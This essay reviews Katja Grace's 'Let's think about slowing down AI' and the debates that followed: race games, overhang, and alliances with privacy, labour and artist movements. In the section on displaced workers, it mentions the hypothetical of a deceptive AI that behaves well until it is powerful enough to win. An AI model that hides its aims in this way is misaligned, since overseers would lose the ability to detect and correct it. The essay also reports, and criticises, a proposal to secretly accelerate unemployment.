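# Katja Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI" and the question of allies with other motives

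## Why did Grace think slowing down AI deserved serious thought?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* is an essay that Katja Grace published on 22 December 2022 for the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, writers and donors who think that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on questions such as when AI will reach particular abilities and whether it is likely to destroy humanity's future. She complained that the community had spent about fifteen years trying to design safe AI but had hardly considered trying to delay dangerous AI. One later review described the essay as very influential. Its readers also discussed whether people who fear extinction should work with people who want AI slowed for other reasons, such as jobs, copyright or privacy, a question Grace had barely touched.

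Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what people intend, while capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. The same companies do both, often with staff who know each other well, which is part of why slowing down AI was an awkward subject to raise.

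### The view she was answering

Scott Alexander had set out the case against confronting AI companies in August 2022, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He noted that the people building AI and the people afraid of it more or less belonged to one friendly community, unlike oil executives and environmental campaigners. Those who feared AI had helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, then the leading companies. Alexander gave three reasons against treating AI companies with the hostility that environmentalists show oil companies.

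The first was that slowing down would give the wrong people the lead. Public shaming works best on companies whose staff already care about safety, and if those companies slowed down, firms such as Facebook would overtake them. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Alexander asked whether one would prefer superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He said he had made up the dates, and that if the real ones were 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of alignment research might change the answer.

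Coordination was another problem. American rules do not bind China, whose government treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and Alexander thought an agreement between the two countries sounded very hard to get. When he told AI policy specialists this, they asked whether reaching one was harder than solving alignment. He conceded the point, and Grace's essay largely expands on it.

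His last reason was the safety field's friendship with AI companies and researchers. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. The field also recruited AI researchers, most of whom liked AI research and might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

### The case for thinking about it

Grace counted three things as slowing down AI. The first was slower progress in general, for example because funding falls. The second was moving people and money from riskier work to safer work, which overlaps with differential technological development, the practice of speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. The third was halting some category of work until people are highly confident it is safe, which for some systems might mean forever. She kept the definition broad on purpose. In her experience, people heard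 "slow down AI" and pictured either terrorism or a utopian world agreement. She had in mind duller measures, such as persuading funders, limiting the supply of chips, or getting laboratories to agree in advance when they would pause. She also suggested a journal that certifies results without printing the details, modelled on the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s.

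Grace's firmest view is that people working on alignment were not ambitious enough about slowing AI down. They thought they might design a good machine capable of taking over the world, yet in the same conversation would dismiss as naive the idea of persuading others not to build a bad one. They put enormous effort into overcoming the enormous obstacles in alignment, but treated obstacles to slowing down as a reason to change the subject. Grace concedes that slowing AI is hard and asks only that both kinds of difficulty be judged by the same standard, so her argument should move even someone who thinks both projects are close to hopeless.

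Grace answered the usual objection, that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, with examples of technologies that were held back or neglected. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or genetically alters people, although a country that did might gain an advantage, and no explicit agreement between countries explains the restraint. Even where nobody objects to a technology, the profit motive can be surprisingly weak. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

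She described another of her cases at more length in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In the 1970s some biologists were putting cancer-causing genes into E. coli, a gut bacterium that spreads between people. Others realised that this might cause a global disaster and called for a moratorium, which held even though many scientists opposed it. Attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California then sorted experiments into classes, set precautions for each class and ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

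These cases are good evidence that technologies are not inevitable, but much weaker evidence that restraint does good. Strep A is on the list because caution there probably led to deaths. When the podcast's hosts asked Grace for a truly dangerous technology that people had slowed, she gave Asilomar as her example, but said she did not know how dangerous the experiments were. Nuclear technology, which she also lists, is a mixed case because governments slowed the building of power stations while their arsenals grew to thousands of warheads. A similar slowdown of AI would hold back useful systems but not military ones.

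Grace thought that people had focused on the hardest kind of coordination, in which every party signs a treaty that it then has an incentive to break. Much coordinated behaviour needs no treaty. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it is bad for them, and almost no one wears Victorian dress in the street, even if they like how it looks, because social norms discourage it. If advanced AI would probably kill its makers along with everyone else, then declining to build it is like declining to eat sand, and spreading accurate information could be most of what coordination requires. If that weren't enough, stigma might reduce the number of people building it, or many governments might separately pass similar rules because they have similar worries.

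The comparison with sand is imperfect, though, because nobody gains from the first mouthful of sand, whereas AI develops through small improvements, most of which have been useful to whoever made them. If one of these steps is fatal, no one knows which, and a single laboratory that guesses wrong can take it even if ninety-nine others hold back. Information can prevent this only once there is enough of it to show where the danger starts.

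Grace thought that slowing down AI could be worthwhile even if a huge effort delayed it by only two years, because safety research and policy work would continue in the meantime. A year of delay is also eight billion person-years, only a small fraction of which has to be useful. Relations between governments change, and public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020, so one year of delay might make further delay possible. She also doubted that the delay would be so short, since regulation and public distaste often hold things up for much longer. But she did not show that the extra time would go to alignment in particular. A rule that burdens AI laboratories with paperwork can also slow their safety teams, which would make the delay less valuable than it seems.

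Grace rejected the idea that asking AI companies for caution would be a "defection" from friendship with them. AI researchers presumably do not want to destroy the world, and many of them share the worry, so such a request is a form of cooperation. She argued that if the companies retaliated, that would reflect who holds power and would not make the request a betrayal. People outside the safety community could not commit such a betrayal in any case.

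Grace writes that she "could go either way" on whether any particular near-term intervention is a good idea. Her "tentative guess is yes," but her main point is that people should think about it.

### The race games

Alexander's first reason assumes that AI companies and countries are in a race. Grace used some simple games to examine whether their incentives make it one. In each game, two players choose whether to build. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes 10 from the other. In what she calls the suicide race, if either player builds, it destroys everything, so both lose 10 and anyone who built loses 1 more. Her third game has an even chance of being either of these.

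| Chance of doom if anyone builds | Neither builds | Both build | Lone builder | The player who held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (arms race) | 0 each | −1 each | +9 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 0 each | −6 each | −1 | −10 |
| 1 (suicide race) | 0 each | −11 each | −11 | −10 |

In the arms race each player does better by building, whatever the other does, while in the suicide race each does better by holding back. In the middle game the best choice depends on the rival. If the rival holds back, building gives −1 and holding back gives 0; if the rival builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10. So each player should copy the other, and "nobody builds" is a stable outcome that both prefer. To reach it, each player needs assurance that the other will hold back, and talking can provide it. In a true arms race talk alone would achieve little, since each side would still gain by breaking its word.

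The boundaries between these situations follow from her numbers. If the chance of doom is *p*, a lone builder can expect 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p*, or 9 − 20*p*. If both build, each can expect −1 − 10*p*. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10 either way, to conquest or to doom. Against a passive rival, building is better than holding back when 9 − 20*p* is above 0, so when *p* is below 0.45. Against an active rival, it is better when −1 − 10*p* is above −10, so when *p* is below 0.9. Below 0.45, building is best whatever the other player does. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each player should copy the other, and above 0.9 building is never best.

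Grace wrote that the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%, a figure from a survey she ran in 2022. In Time in May 2023, she wrote that nearly half of the more than 550 researchers she had asked gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The 2023 round reached 2,778 researchers. On a question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, 1,321 of them gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share giving at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results of a 2024 round as coming soon. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November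 on a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI.

Nearly all of those probabilities are far below 0.45, so Grace's game, taken literally, supports racing. Her own probability is also far below 0.45. She put it at about 19% in the Hear This Idea interview, adding that it had perhaps risen since.

The model shouldn't be taken literally. Grace says the payoffs are made up, and the result depends heavily on giving conquest by a rival and the death of everyone the same payoff, −10. If the payoff for extinction is −*D* instead, the lower boundary becomes 9/(10 + *D*). The boundary drops from 0.45 to about 0.08 if extinction is ten times as bad as losing to the rival, and to 0.05, the median researcher's estimate, if it is seventeen times as bad. For someone who thinks the gap is larger than that, as many people would, a 5% risk is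 enough that the situation is no longer an arms race.

The upper boundary stays at 0.9 however bad extinction is, because in her game a second builder adds nothing to the danger from the first. That seems wrong for AI, where a close competitor is a reason to cut corners. Suppose extinction has a payoff of −100, and its probability is 0.5 with one builder and 0.6 with two. The expected payoff is then −61 for joining in and −55 for holding back, so a selfish player should hold back even when a rival is already building. The decision depends mainly on how much risk the second builder adds and how much worse extinction is than coming second, and the survey figures don't settle either question.

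Grace also made a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one of her settings, going as slowly as possible comes out best even though the assumptions seem to support racing. Unaligned AGI carries only a 7% chance of doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in mediocre values for the near term, and the rival has somewhat worse judgement and puts everything into capabilities. Putting all of one's own effort into safety cuts the chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but half of that safety work carries over to the rival. Bringing the certain winner halfway to safety is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely. The result would not hold if the rival ignored other people's safety research. Grace did not think the models were very good, and concluded from them only that the right speed depends on many uncertain quantities.

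Grace has continued to make this argument. In Time she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than someone else would. She also noted that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal which company wins, though it hardly matters to most people. This casts doubt on her earlier hope that good information might be enough, since developers who stand to gain personally can understand the danger to everyone and still go ahead. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) separates two claims that people confuse: that companies are racing, and that racing is in their interest. If cities competed to drag wooden horses through their gates, the competition would not be evidence of what was inside.

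### Objections to slowing as such

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had two main reasons for being sceptical of a slowdown, leaving aside whether it was feasible. One was overhang, the unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a slowdown and could allow a sudden jump when it ends. Matuschak explains in *Slow down AI*, a set of personal notes, that hardware and algorithms keep improving even when training runs are on hold. This makes it easier for a defector to train a dangerous model, and if the ban is suddenly lifted, everyone can leap ahead at once. For instance, if the cost of a given training run halved each year, developers could afford a model eight times the size of their last one after a three-year pause.

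In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace granted that if the underlying hardware trend is what matters, cancelling the next big language model might leave real progress unchanged and only stop people from seeing it. This worry applies mostly to pauses in training or release. It applies less to limits on the production and sale of chips, which were on her original list, because they slow the hardware build-up itself, though algorithms would still improve.

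Shah's other reason was a version of Alexander's first. Public pressure might produce limits on computing power that bind the companies which talk about AGI and employ safety teams, but miss those which scoff at the idea and say they are only building powerful tools. A rule could avoid that by applying to the amount of computing power used, whatever the developer calls the product. Grace's own answer, in the interview, was that if nobody knows how to align a powerful AI system, it helps very little that the person switching it on is nice. Shah's point therefore matters more the closer the careful companies are to a method that works, and someone who thinks they nearly have one should want them to keep their lead.

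Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed with many of the essay's specific points but objected to grouping them under the phrase "slowing down AI". He wrote that reducing investment in computing power, restricting access to it, moving people into safety work, releasing models more cautiously and raising the alarm are very different activities, and that some were already under way. He preferred to reserve the phrase for slowing the improvement of the world's AI capabilities, whether or not anyone deploys them. Another reader asked whether holding back products would reduce funding and therefore slow progress. Brundage replied that computing had become cheaper mostly for other reasons, such as general advances in semiconductors and the market for video games, though he said this might be changing.

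"Slowing down AI" seems to me too broad a label for one verdict. Brundage was right that an argument that works for chip limits may fail for delayed releases, yet Grace gives everything on her list the same tentative yes. By the time of the Hear This Idea interview, she was making a similar distinction herself, between delaying the start of training runs and delaying releases, and said she had been thinking most about the choice between them.

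Other readers wanted to prepare now but slow AI later, because a month of delay just before the dangerous systems arrive could be worth more than a month today. Alignment research may also go better with advanced models to study. Matuschak thinks this is probably true of one method, training models on human feedback, but notes that much of the progress in understanding what happens inside neural networks has come from very small ones. Another worry is that if campaigners win a pause and nothing terrible follows, people may not listen the second time.

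Grace replied in the Hear This Idea interview that worriers gain credibility if events prove them right, so credibility is more like a bet than a fixed budget. She liked the odds because she expected AI to keep looking frightening. She also thought it easier to slow a technology before particular people stand to make fortunes from it the following year. And she distrusted the plan of letting a careful company build a lead and then stop just before AGI. The company might not pick the right moment, or might not wait long while others caught up, and a six-month pause now could well be longer than any it would volunteer then. She had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, partly because she thought even a failed attempt would help the next one if it drew enough attention.

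All of this depends on her guess that a first slowdown makes a second one easier, and she had little direct evidence for it. One of the podcast's hosts suggested Asilomar as an example. He said the biologists' moratorium may have mattered less for the experiments it stopped than for the habit it left behind, which he thought still shapes how scientists approach gene editing.

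## Can people who do not fear extinction help slow dangerous AI?

Grace wrote about people outside the AI safety community in a few scattered passages, but she did not propose an alliance with anyone. She mostly had in mind people who might come to share her fear of extinction, not people who object to AI on other grounds.

Grace addresses this most directly when she complains about people who ask only what "we" should do. Even if the AI safety community had good reasons not to try to slow AI, she writes, many people outside it "have a stake in this" and some of them could act. She includes governments, arguing that if the United States would accept limits on AI but fears that China would press ahead, then China is in an excellent position to propose them. Grace doesn't specify what stake she means. If AI might kill everyone, then everyone has a stake, so the passage allows for allies with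 other motives but doesn't require them.

Two tactics on Grace's list come closer. One is to get researchers, funders and chip makers to stop advancing AI "even if they don't agree with you", through negotiation, payments or public criticism. But the people who disagree would be targets of that campaign rather than members. The other is to help organise people who are already concerned. That could include an illustrator worried about her income, though Grace thought the concerned strangers she met had fears closer to AI killing everyone than to biased algorithms. A makeup artist in a shop gave her a long rant about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago excitedly agreed with her about them.

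She also described a way for opposition to spread among people who don't accept the reasons for it. She suggested that norms about acceptable speech can last with few true believers because people punish both those who break the norm and those who don't join in the punishing. A norm against dangerous AI research might work similarly, with people supporting it because they fear disapproval rather than because they are offered something they want.

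Grace's section "Obstruction doesn't need discernment" gives the most support to the idea of allies with other motives. She was answering the worry that ignorant regulators and a frightened public would demand the wrong measures. She replied that ignorant regulations slow things down every day, usually by accident, and that people who know nothing about genetic engineering have held it back simply by disliking it. She added that wrecking a car takes much less understanding than making it run well. She therefore tentatively expected that efforts to slow things in the vicinity of AI would slow AI on net, even if they were poorly aimed. If she is right, the obstructors' motives hardly matter, though she did not draw that conclusion herself.

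Grace's own experience complicates the view that people who do not fear extinction can help slow dangerous AI. She thought that European data protection rules and research ethics procedures accounted for perhaps more than half the effort of her survey of AI researchers, though she said she might have misunderstood the rules. So privacy law can slow research without anyone intending it. But the research in this case was a study of AI risk, and AI companies carried on training larger models.

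In the Hear This Idea interview, after the 2023 pause letter, Grace still did not discuss alliances. She liked the idea of informing many well-intentioned people who hold "different levers that you can't see", but called this a speculative take. She also pointed out that people want much more from AI than survival. Someone whose life depends on an automated decision wants to know why the system made it, and she thought this was impossible with the AI of the time. Meeting that demand would take a slowdown and a lot more work on transparency, which gives people a reason to slow AI other than extinction. But she also said that slowing the consequences of AI without slowing the underlying improvement could make things worse, and most demands from people with other motives concern the consequences.

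### Would privacy campaigners ask for limits on computing power?

In the comments on Katja Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI", Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, argued that a serious slowdown would require scientists and policymakers to believe in the danger, and that most of them did not. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety community organiser, replied that plenty of people didn't need the extinction argument, because movements for AI ethics, privacy and digital democracy (using technology to give citizens more say in decisions) already opposed the way companies were scaling up their models. Ellen thought working with these movements might not be much harder than investing in safety research.

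Shulman doubted that such movements would ask for the right thing. People who care about privacy and think that AI takeover is nonsense would demand something like the European Union's privacy rules. They would not demand that a company train a model on $10 million of chips instead of $10 billion, and if they did, policymakers would not see how that would protect privacy. They might even oppose measures against a disaster they consider imaginary, which Shulman said already happened sometimes. Movements for privacy and digital democracy had also had little success in China.

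Ellen knew of no movement like this. The ethics campaigners he had in mind wanted Western companies to stop concentrating power, and the privacy campaigners wanted a ban on training models on people's data without permission. He cited the Stochastic Parrots paper, co-written by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which gives several reasons not to scale up language models quickly: the environmental harm from the computing, careless selection of training data, and the failure to involve the people affected. He also quoted the economist Glen Weyl, who regarded the rationalists (a community that overlaps heavily with AI safety) as allies in limiting the race for investment in AI capabilities, but as likely adversaries on some other issues.

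Shulman accepted that some leaders of these movements disliked large models, but he didn't think this was a core concern. He argued that campaigns make much more progress on their main grievance than on secondary items from their leaders' wish lists. Privacy campaigners, for example, had never concentrated on banning computers, and would have failed if they had. Worries about automation and creative work tend to lead to payments for creators, a universal basic income or open-source AI. Even a ban on training with published human writing would not prevent AGI, he argued, since developers could use AI-generated text or data that users hand over under a service's terms. He also quoted remarks in which Gebru mocked the idea of an AGI apocalypse. Ellen conceded that some of these readings were fair, and that Jaron Lanier, another industry critic he had cited, seemed to dismiss AGI completely.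 But he maintained that Gebru was sceptical of science-fiction accounts of AGI and of the motives of people working on it, and had not denied that it could be a risk.

At Ellen's request, a commenter who had campaigned for internet privacy in the 1990s, apparently Koen Holtman, described the movement's record. The commenter said it had failed to stop large companies and governments from collecting everyone's data, but had been more successful at limiting what they may do with it. Its demands for fairness and transparency had become part of European and Californian law and had influenced AI research.

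This record mostly supports Shulman. Privacy campaigners won restrictions on how data is used but failed to limit its accumulation. The equivalent for AI would be rules about which decisions a model may make, with no limit on how powerful a model a company may train. Grace's warning about slowing only the consequences would then apply.

But Shulman was asking whether privacy measures would block AGI, and for Grace even a short delay could be worth having. A real ban on training with people's writing without their permission would have disrupted every leading language model of 2022. Developers might eventually have found substitutes, but that would have taken time. I therefore doubt Ellen's case more on whether the movements could win such a ban than on whether it would slow AI. His environmental example holds up better against Shulman's objection than privacy does. The energy needed to train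 a model grows with the computing power used, so a limit on computing power is a natural remedy for someone who objects to the energy use, though cleaner electricity is another.

Shulman also argued more generally that if the risk is large, researchers can demonstrate it, and a scientific consensus would produce a far bigger response than privacy campaigners could achieve. He thought a small risk would matter less to policy because researchers could not demonstrate it. He could not see how the risk could be large without knowledge of it being central to winning such difficult measures. His argument leaves out the possibility that the risk is large but nobody can prove it in time. In that case, support for slowing AI might come mostly from people with other motives.

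He also thought public worry about AI was weak, and pointed out that fossil fuel production and nuclear arsenals continue even though people worry more about climate change and nuclear war. Another commenter replied that governments slowed genetically modified crops, although the public felt less strongly about them than about climate change, and that opponents hindered nuclear power too. The commenter argued that fossil fuels are harder to restrict because they are entrenched across the economy and costly to replace, whereas modified crops were new, so governments could restrict them without large immediate costs. Nuclear power was in between, because many plants already existed but a society could still decide to build fewer new ones. The commenter admitted that nuclear arsenals didn't quite fit this explanation.

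If that explanation is right, the strength of public feeling matters less than how much a government would lose by acting on it. That was encouraging for slowing AI in 2022, when few businesses depended on large language models, but it becomes less so as more of them do. Also, people grow crops and build power stations in the open, where local opposition can stop them, while a company can train a model in a country whose public doesn't mind and sell access to it everywhere else.

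### What blunt opposition would also stop

Grace insisted that opposing AGI was not luddism, which she took to mean opposing technological progress. Someone who expects AGI to destroy the world can exclude it from their ideal future for the same reason they would exclude radioactive toothpaste. She hoped that narrower systems, especially in medicine, could provide many of the benefits people wanted from AI, perhaps including progress against ageing.

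One commenter thought this was hard to reconcile with her claim about obstruction. The commenter argued that choosing good technologies over bad ones takes discernment, and that a campaign without it discourages work across a whole area. Such a campaign is more luddite, does more harm and gives people more legitimate reasons to oppose it, though the commenter agreed that it might still be worthwhile given the danger. The two claims would be compatible if dangerous research were easy to tell from the rest, but Grace had not argued that it was.

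The same commenter argued that even if dangerous research were easy to identify, campaigners who pointed to it precisely would also show ambitious people where the exciting research is. The commenter thought this had already happened with AGI, and suggested instead taking each researcher's proposal for building AGI, leaving aside whether it would work, and explaining how things would go badly if it did.

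Grace can consistently predict that clumsy opposition would slow AI and wish that people would be selective. But a movement with other motives would choose different targets. A privacy campaigner has more reason to object to a medical system trained on patients' records than to a general model trained on physics papers and computer code. People who want explanations for automated decisions will care about diagnosis and welfare payments long before they care about a model that designs other models. So rules made for these reasons could fall hardest on the narrow, useful systems that Grace wanted to keep.

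Badly aimed rules might also fail to slow AGI at all. Another commenter tentatively guessed that even a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would switch from building bigger models to finding better algorithms. If a rule aimed directly at large models would speed up AGI, Grace needs more than her comparison with cars to support her expectation that poorly aimed efforts would help on net.

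### Could displaced workers win a ban?

Privacy is a hard case for Ellen, because a company could in principle build an extremely capable model that respects everyone's privacy. Shulman's objection should be weakest for workers who lose their jobs to AI, because they object to what the technology can do, and more capable systems would worsen the harm they object to.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, propose relying on such workers. They were replying to three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who had argued that preventing small AI accidents might increase existential risk, because a public that never sees an accident won't support a ban. Those three suggested letting accidents happen and using them to win one. Sterri and Skjelbred think accidents are too unreliable. A company can present a small one as a fixable glitch, a near-extinction might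 come too late, and a deceptive AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to win. They put their hopes in unemployment, by the following steps:

1. AI replaces workers in many sectors faster than they can retrain, and some don't bother to retrain because they expect AI to take the next job too.
2. The losses cause widespread anger, as they did among the Luddites.
3. Because the shock is sudden and comes from outside, workers see it as a shared crisis and not as a personal failure to keep up.
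4. Unions join with economic justice groups, and perhaps with small businesses and employers' organisations that also stand to lose.
5. These movements coordinate across borders and force governments to sign and enforce a ban on frontier AI research, which incidentally protects everyone from extinction.

Because an uprising would need a sudden shock, they say their argument might favour speeding up automation in the short run. It might also favour opposing job protections, taxes on AI and a basic income, since anything that softens the shock makes an uprising less likely. They grant that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments, international tension and more skilled people willing to commit atrocities. They consider it less bad than allowing accidents, because people generally accept automation as a permissible way of harming workers, given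 its long-run benefits. Nobody can credibly lead workers against automation after helping to bring it about, so one part of the safety community would have to speed it up while another built the coalition. The plan would fail if it became public, and they leave open whether the community could keep it secret.

The last step is the weakest. Angry workers want an income and some security, and governments can offer both without restricting frontier research. Sterri and Skjelbred include several such measures in their list of policies that would prevent mobilisation. Shulman had predicted that worries about automation would lead to things like a basic income. Even workers who insist on keeping their jobs could settle for a ban on using AI in their trades. Sterri and Skjelbred say that a ban on deployment would probably not stop research into dangerous systems, and so could create an overhang.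 They offer this as a reason not to slow automation early, but the same problem would arise if a union won limits on deployment and then stopped campaigning.

So a grievance about capability removes only part of Shulman's objection. Limiting AI research would make sense as a remedy for job losses, though not for breaches of privacy, but other remedies would help workers sooner and cost governments less. A ban would also need careful drafting. The authors worry that a labour movement might stigmatise or ban alignment research along with other AI research, though they hope it could learn to tell the two apart.

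Timing is the other difficulty, since AI could become dangerous before employers have adopted it widely enough to cause mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that automation should come first, because developers need enormous investment and must keep launching products that show investors a profit. But investors can fund years of research on the expectation of profit, and products can earn a great deal without putting most people out of work. They also observe that businesses had been slow to adopt AI even though the best models could already do large parts of many office jobs. They take this as a sign that automation could be sped up, but it also supports the objection about timing, because it is evidence that job losses lag behind capability.

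They also count the expectation of automation, and people who expect to lose their jobs can organise before that happens, which would help with the timing. But an expectation that builds over several years is not a sudden shock, and it gives governments time to make concessions.

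## Is it wise to back restrictions that others want for other reasons?

In December 2022, digital artists held a mass protest against AI-generated images on ArtStation, a site where they display their work. A few people were also planning to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law. Some people who feared extinction from AI thought they should join in because it might slow AI down. Four days after Grace's essay appeared, Matthew Barnett (2022) argued in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* that joining would probably be a mistake. He used "neo-luddites" to mean people who oppose AI because it threatens livelihoods. He posted the piece on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where much of the AI safety community talks.

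Barnett sympathised with many of Grace's arguments, and he didn't object to telling the artists, in effect, "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason". He did object to helping them pass their own policies in the belief that any delay is better than none. He also disagreed with them about AI art, because he thought nearly free, personalised entertainment would be enormously valuable, but his argument about strategy doesn't depend on that.

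### Could a badly aimed rule make AI harder to align?

Developers need computing power, data and better algorithms, and if a law restricts one, progress in the others continues. Barnett concluded that a restriction changes what kind of AI people build as well as how soon. Some kinds may be much easier to align than others, so he cared less about slowing everything than about differential technological development. People who want to protect artists' incomes will choose rules for that purpose, and those rules will favour safer AI only by coincidence. Bad rules are also hard to replace, so passing one now might prevent a better one later. Barnett also mentioned the risk of an overhang, but said it was not his main reason.

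Barnett gave the example of the US Congress rewriting copyright law so that companies could train commercial models only on very permissively licensed material, such as works in the public domain. Copyright in old American books lasts 95 years, so talking to such a model might feel like talking to someone from the 1920s. A more serious problem was that a laboratory might no longer be able to get particular data it needed for alignment. Nobody knew which data would matter, and Barnett thought this was a reason not to restrict data through a law written for another purpose.

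Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, suggested that the harm might come about because language models acquire human values mainly by imitating what people write. A smaller pool of writers, he argued, would give a less reliable copy of those values and leave many people's values out. The comparison with the 1920s is exaggerated, because Wikipedia has an open licence and US federal documents are in the public domain from the start. But a model trained on encyclopaedia articles and government reports would still miss much of how people talk to each other.

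Other readers doubted that alignment needs this kind of data. Jsevillamol thought the useful material was more likely to be scores and direct feedback, most of which isn't public. Stricter copyright might increase the supply of good datasets, because few companies will pay to assemble one that others can copy freely. John Maxwell argued that an alignment method that fails on public-domain text is probably unsound, since the whole internet is also an arbitrary sample of the data that could exist.

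Barnett replied that quantities matter. He leaned, with little confidence, towards thinking that losing 98% of the data would not decide whether alignment succeeds, and he thought it very unlikely that an arbitrary restriction would help. This concedes a lot, because if even the extreme version of his example probably wouldn't change alignment's outcome, a modest delay to capabilities could outweigh the harm.

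A commenter called scasper argued that a rule should be judged by how much it hinders alignment research compared with risky research, and asked for a concrete story in which a copyright law would hinder alignment more. Pope's argument is the closest the discussion comes to such a story, but capabilities depend on human writing at least as heavily as values do. Scasper also argued that restrictions on image generators would slow a branch of research that might feed into riskier systems, reduce the revenue of companies building them, and set legal precedents that could apply to other kinds of AI. Lauro Langosco agreed that the obvious effect of any strong restriction on data is to slow capabilities, and that the effects on alignment are more speculative.

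Remmelt Ellen, who had argued with Shulman in the comments on Grace's essay, thought the question was misplaced. He believed that nobody can ever make AGI safe, so he saw no point in protecting the data that alignment researchers might want. His conclusion follows from his premise, but most people in the debate didn't share that premise.

### When is a limit too strict?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, gave the most careful account of how a restriction might backfire. She thinks that current algorithms lack some key ingredients of AGI. With enough data and computing power, training might produce the missing ingredients anyway, as evolution did when it produced humans, and the resulting AI would probably have aims that nobody intended. Developers who already knew all the key algorithms would need fewer resources than this brute-force approach to build an AGI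 if they ignored alignment. An aligned AGI would take more, because safeguards require extra resources, but Kosoy guessed that it would still take less than brute force.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaligned AGI built with the right algorithms takes 10 units of resources, an aligned one takes 30, and brute force takes 100.

| Legal limit | What developers could build |
|---|---|
| 200 | Any of the three |
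| 50 | An aligned AGI, or an unaligned one if they know the key algorithms |
| 20 | Only an unaligned AGI, if they know the key algorithms |
| 5 | No AGI |

The best limit is between 30 and 100, which allows an aligned design but not brute force. A limit of 20 is stricter but worse, because it rules out the aligned design and leaves an unaligned one within reach. A limit of 5 gives more time, but if regulators then relax it gradually, it will pass through the range from 10 to 30 before anyone can build the aligned version. If Kosoy's guess is wrong and an aligned design takes more resources than brute force, no limit can allow the aligned design without also allowing brute force.

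Kosoy thought that most restrictions on data and computing power might well do more good than harm, but she called the overall conclusion uncertain. Her model supports Barnett in one respect, since artists have no reason to aim for the middle of that range. But safety researchers didn't know where the thresholds were either, so a rule they designed could also miss, which makes Barnett's insistence on careful targeting less persuasive.

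### What happened to copyright

American courts have not moved towards Barnett's public-domain scenario. In June 2025, two judges in California found that AI companies' training was fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. One of them said, however, that copying for training will often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use is still an open question.

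The biggest remaining dispute is over OpenAI's models. Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, highlighted an October 2025 ruling in the Authors Guild's case against the company, which was still ongoing at the time.

Copyright has so far cost at least one developer a lot of money. Barnett's fear that it would confine developers to old books has not come true, and scasper had doubted that Congress would pass anything like the law in Barnett's example. But scasper's hope that copyright would slow risky work has not come true either, and the precedents of June 2025 favoured the developers. The Anthropic settlement is closer to Shulman's prediction that such campaigns would end in payments to creators.

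The artists' own demands were also milder than Barnett's example suggested. The commenter c.trout, who was happy to be called a luddite, said that visual artists wanted developers to ask permission or pay, as they already had to do with music. C.trout had heard no one propose a ban on collecting ordinary text from the internet. The courts have not given artists a general right to refuse, but a later ruling or statute still could.

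Barnett's worry about entrenched rules is untested. The judges were applying existing copyright law, so there is no new agency or licensing system that would be hard to remove.

### Who gets to choose the rules?

Several readers thought Barnett was attacking a plan that nobody had proposed. Scasper distinguished adopting the artists' agenda from working with them for a particular purpose. Langosco said that a successful alliance would push only for interests that both sides share. Jsevillamol tried this with three laws that the protesters seemed likely to support. Jsevillamol thought compulsory labels on AI-generated content looked slightly good for safety, but was undecided about removing copyright protection from AI images and about requiring permission before training.

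Barnett was asking for less than some readers thought. He wouldn't fund the artists' lobbying group, but he wasn't telling anyone to avoid neo-luddites, and he changed his title back to "Slightly against" to make his mixed feelings clear. David Manheim complained that a general warning about allies doesn't help anyone judge an actual bill and might discourage useful policy work. But he agreed with Barnett that donating to the lobbying group was not effective, and whether to donate was the one decision people faced that month.

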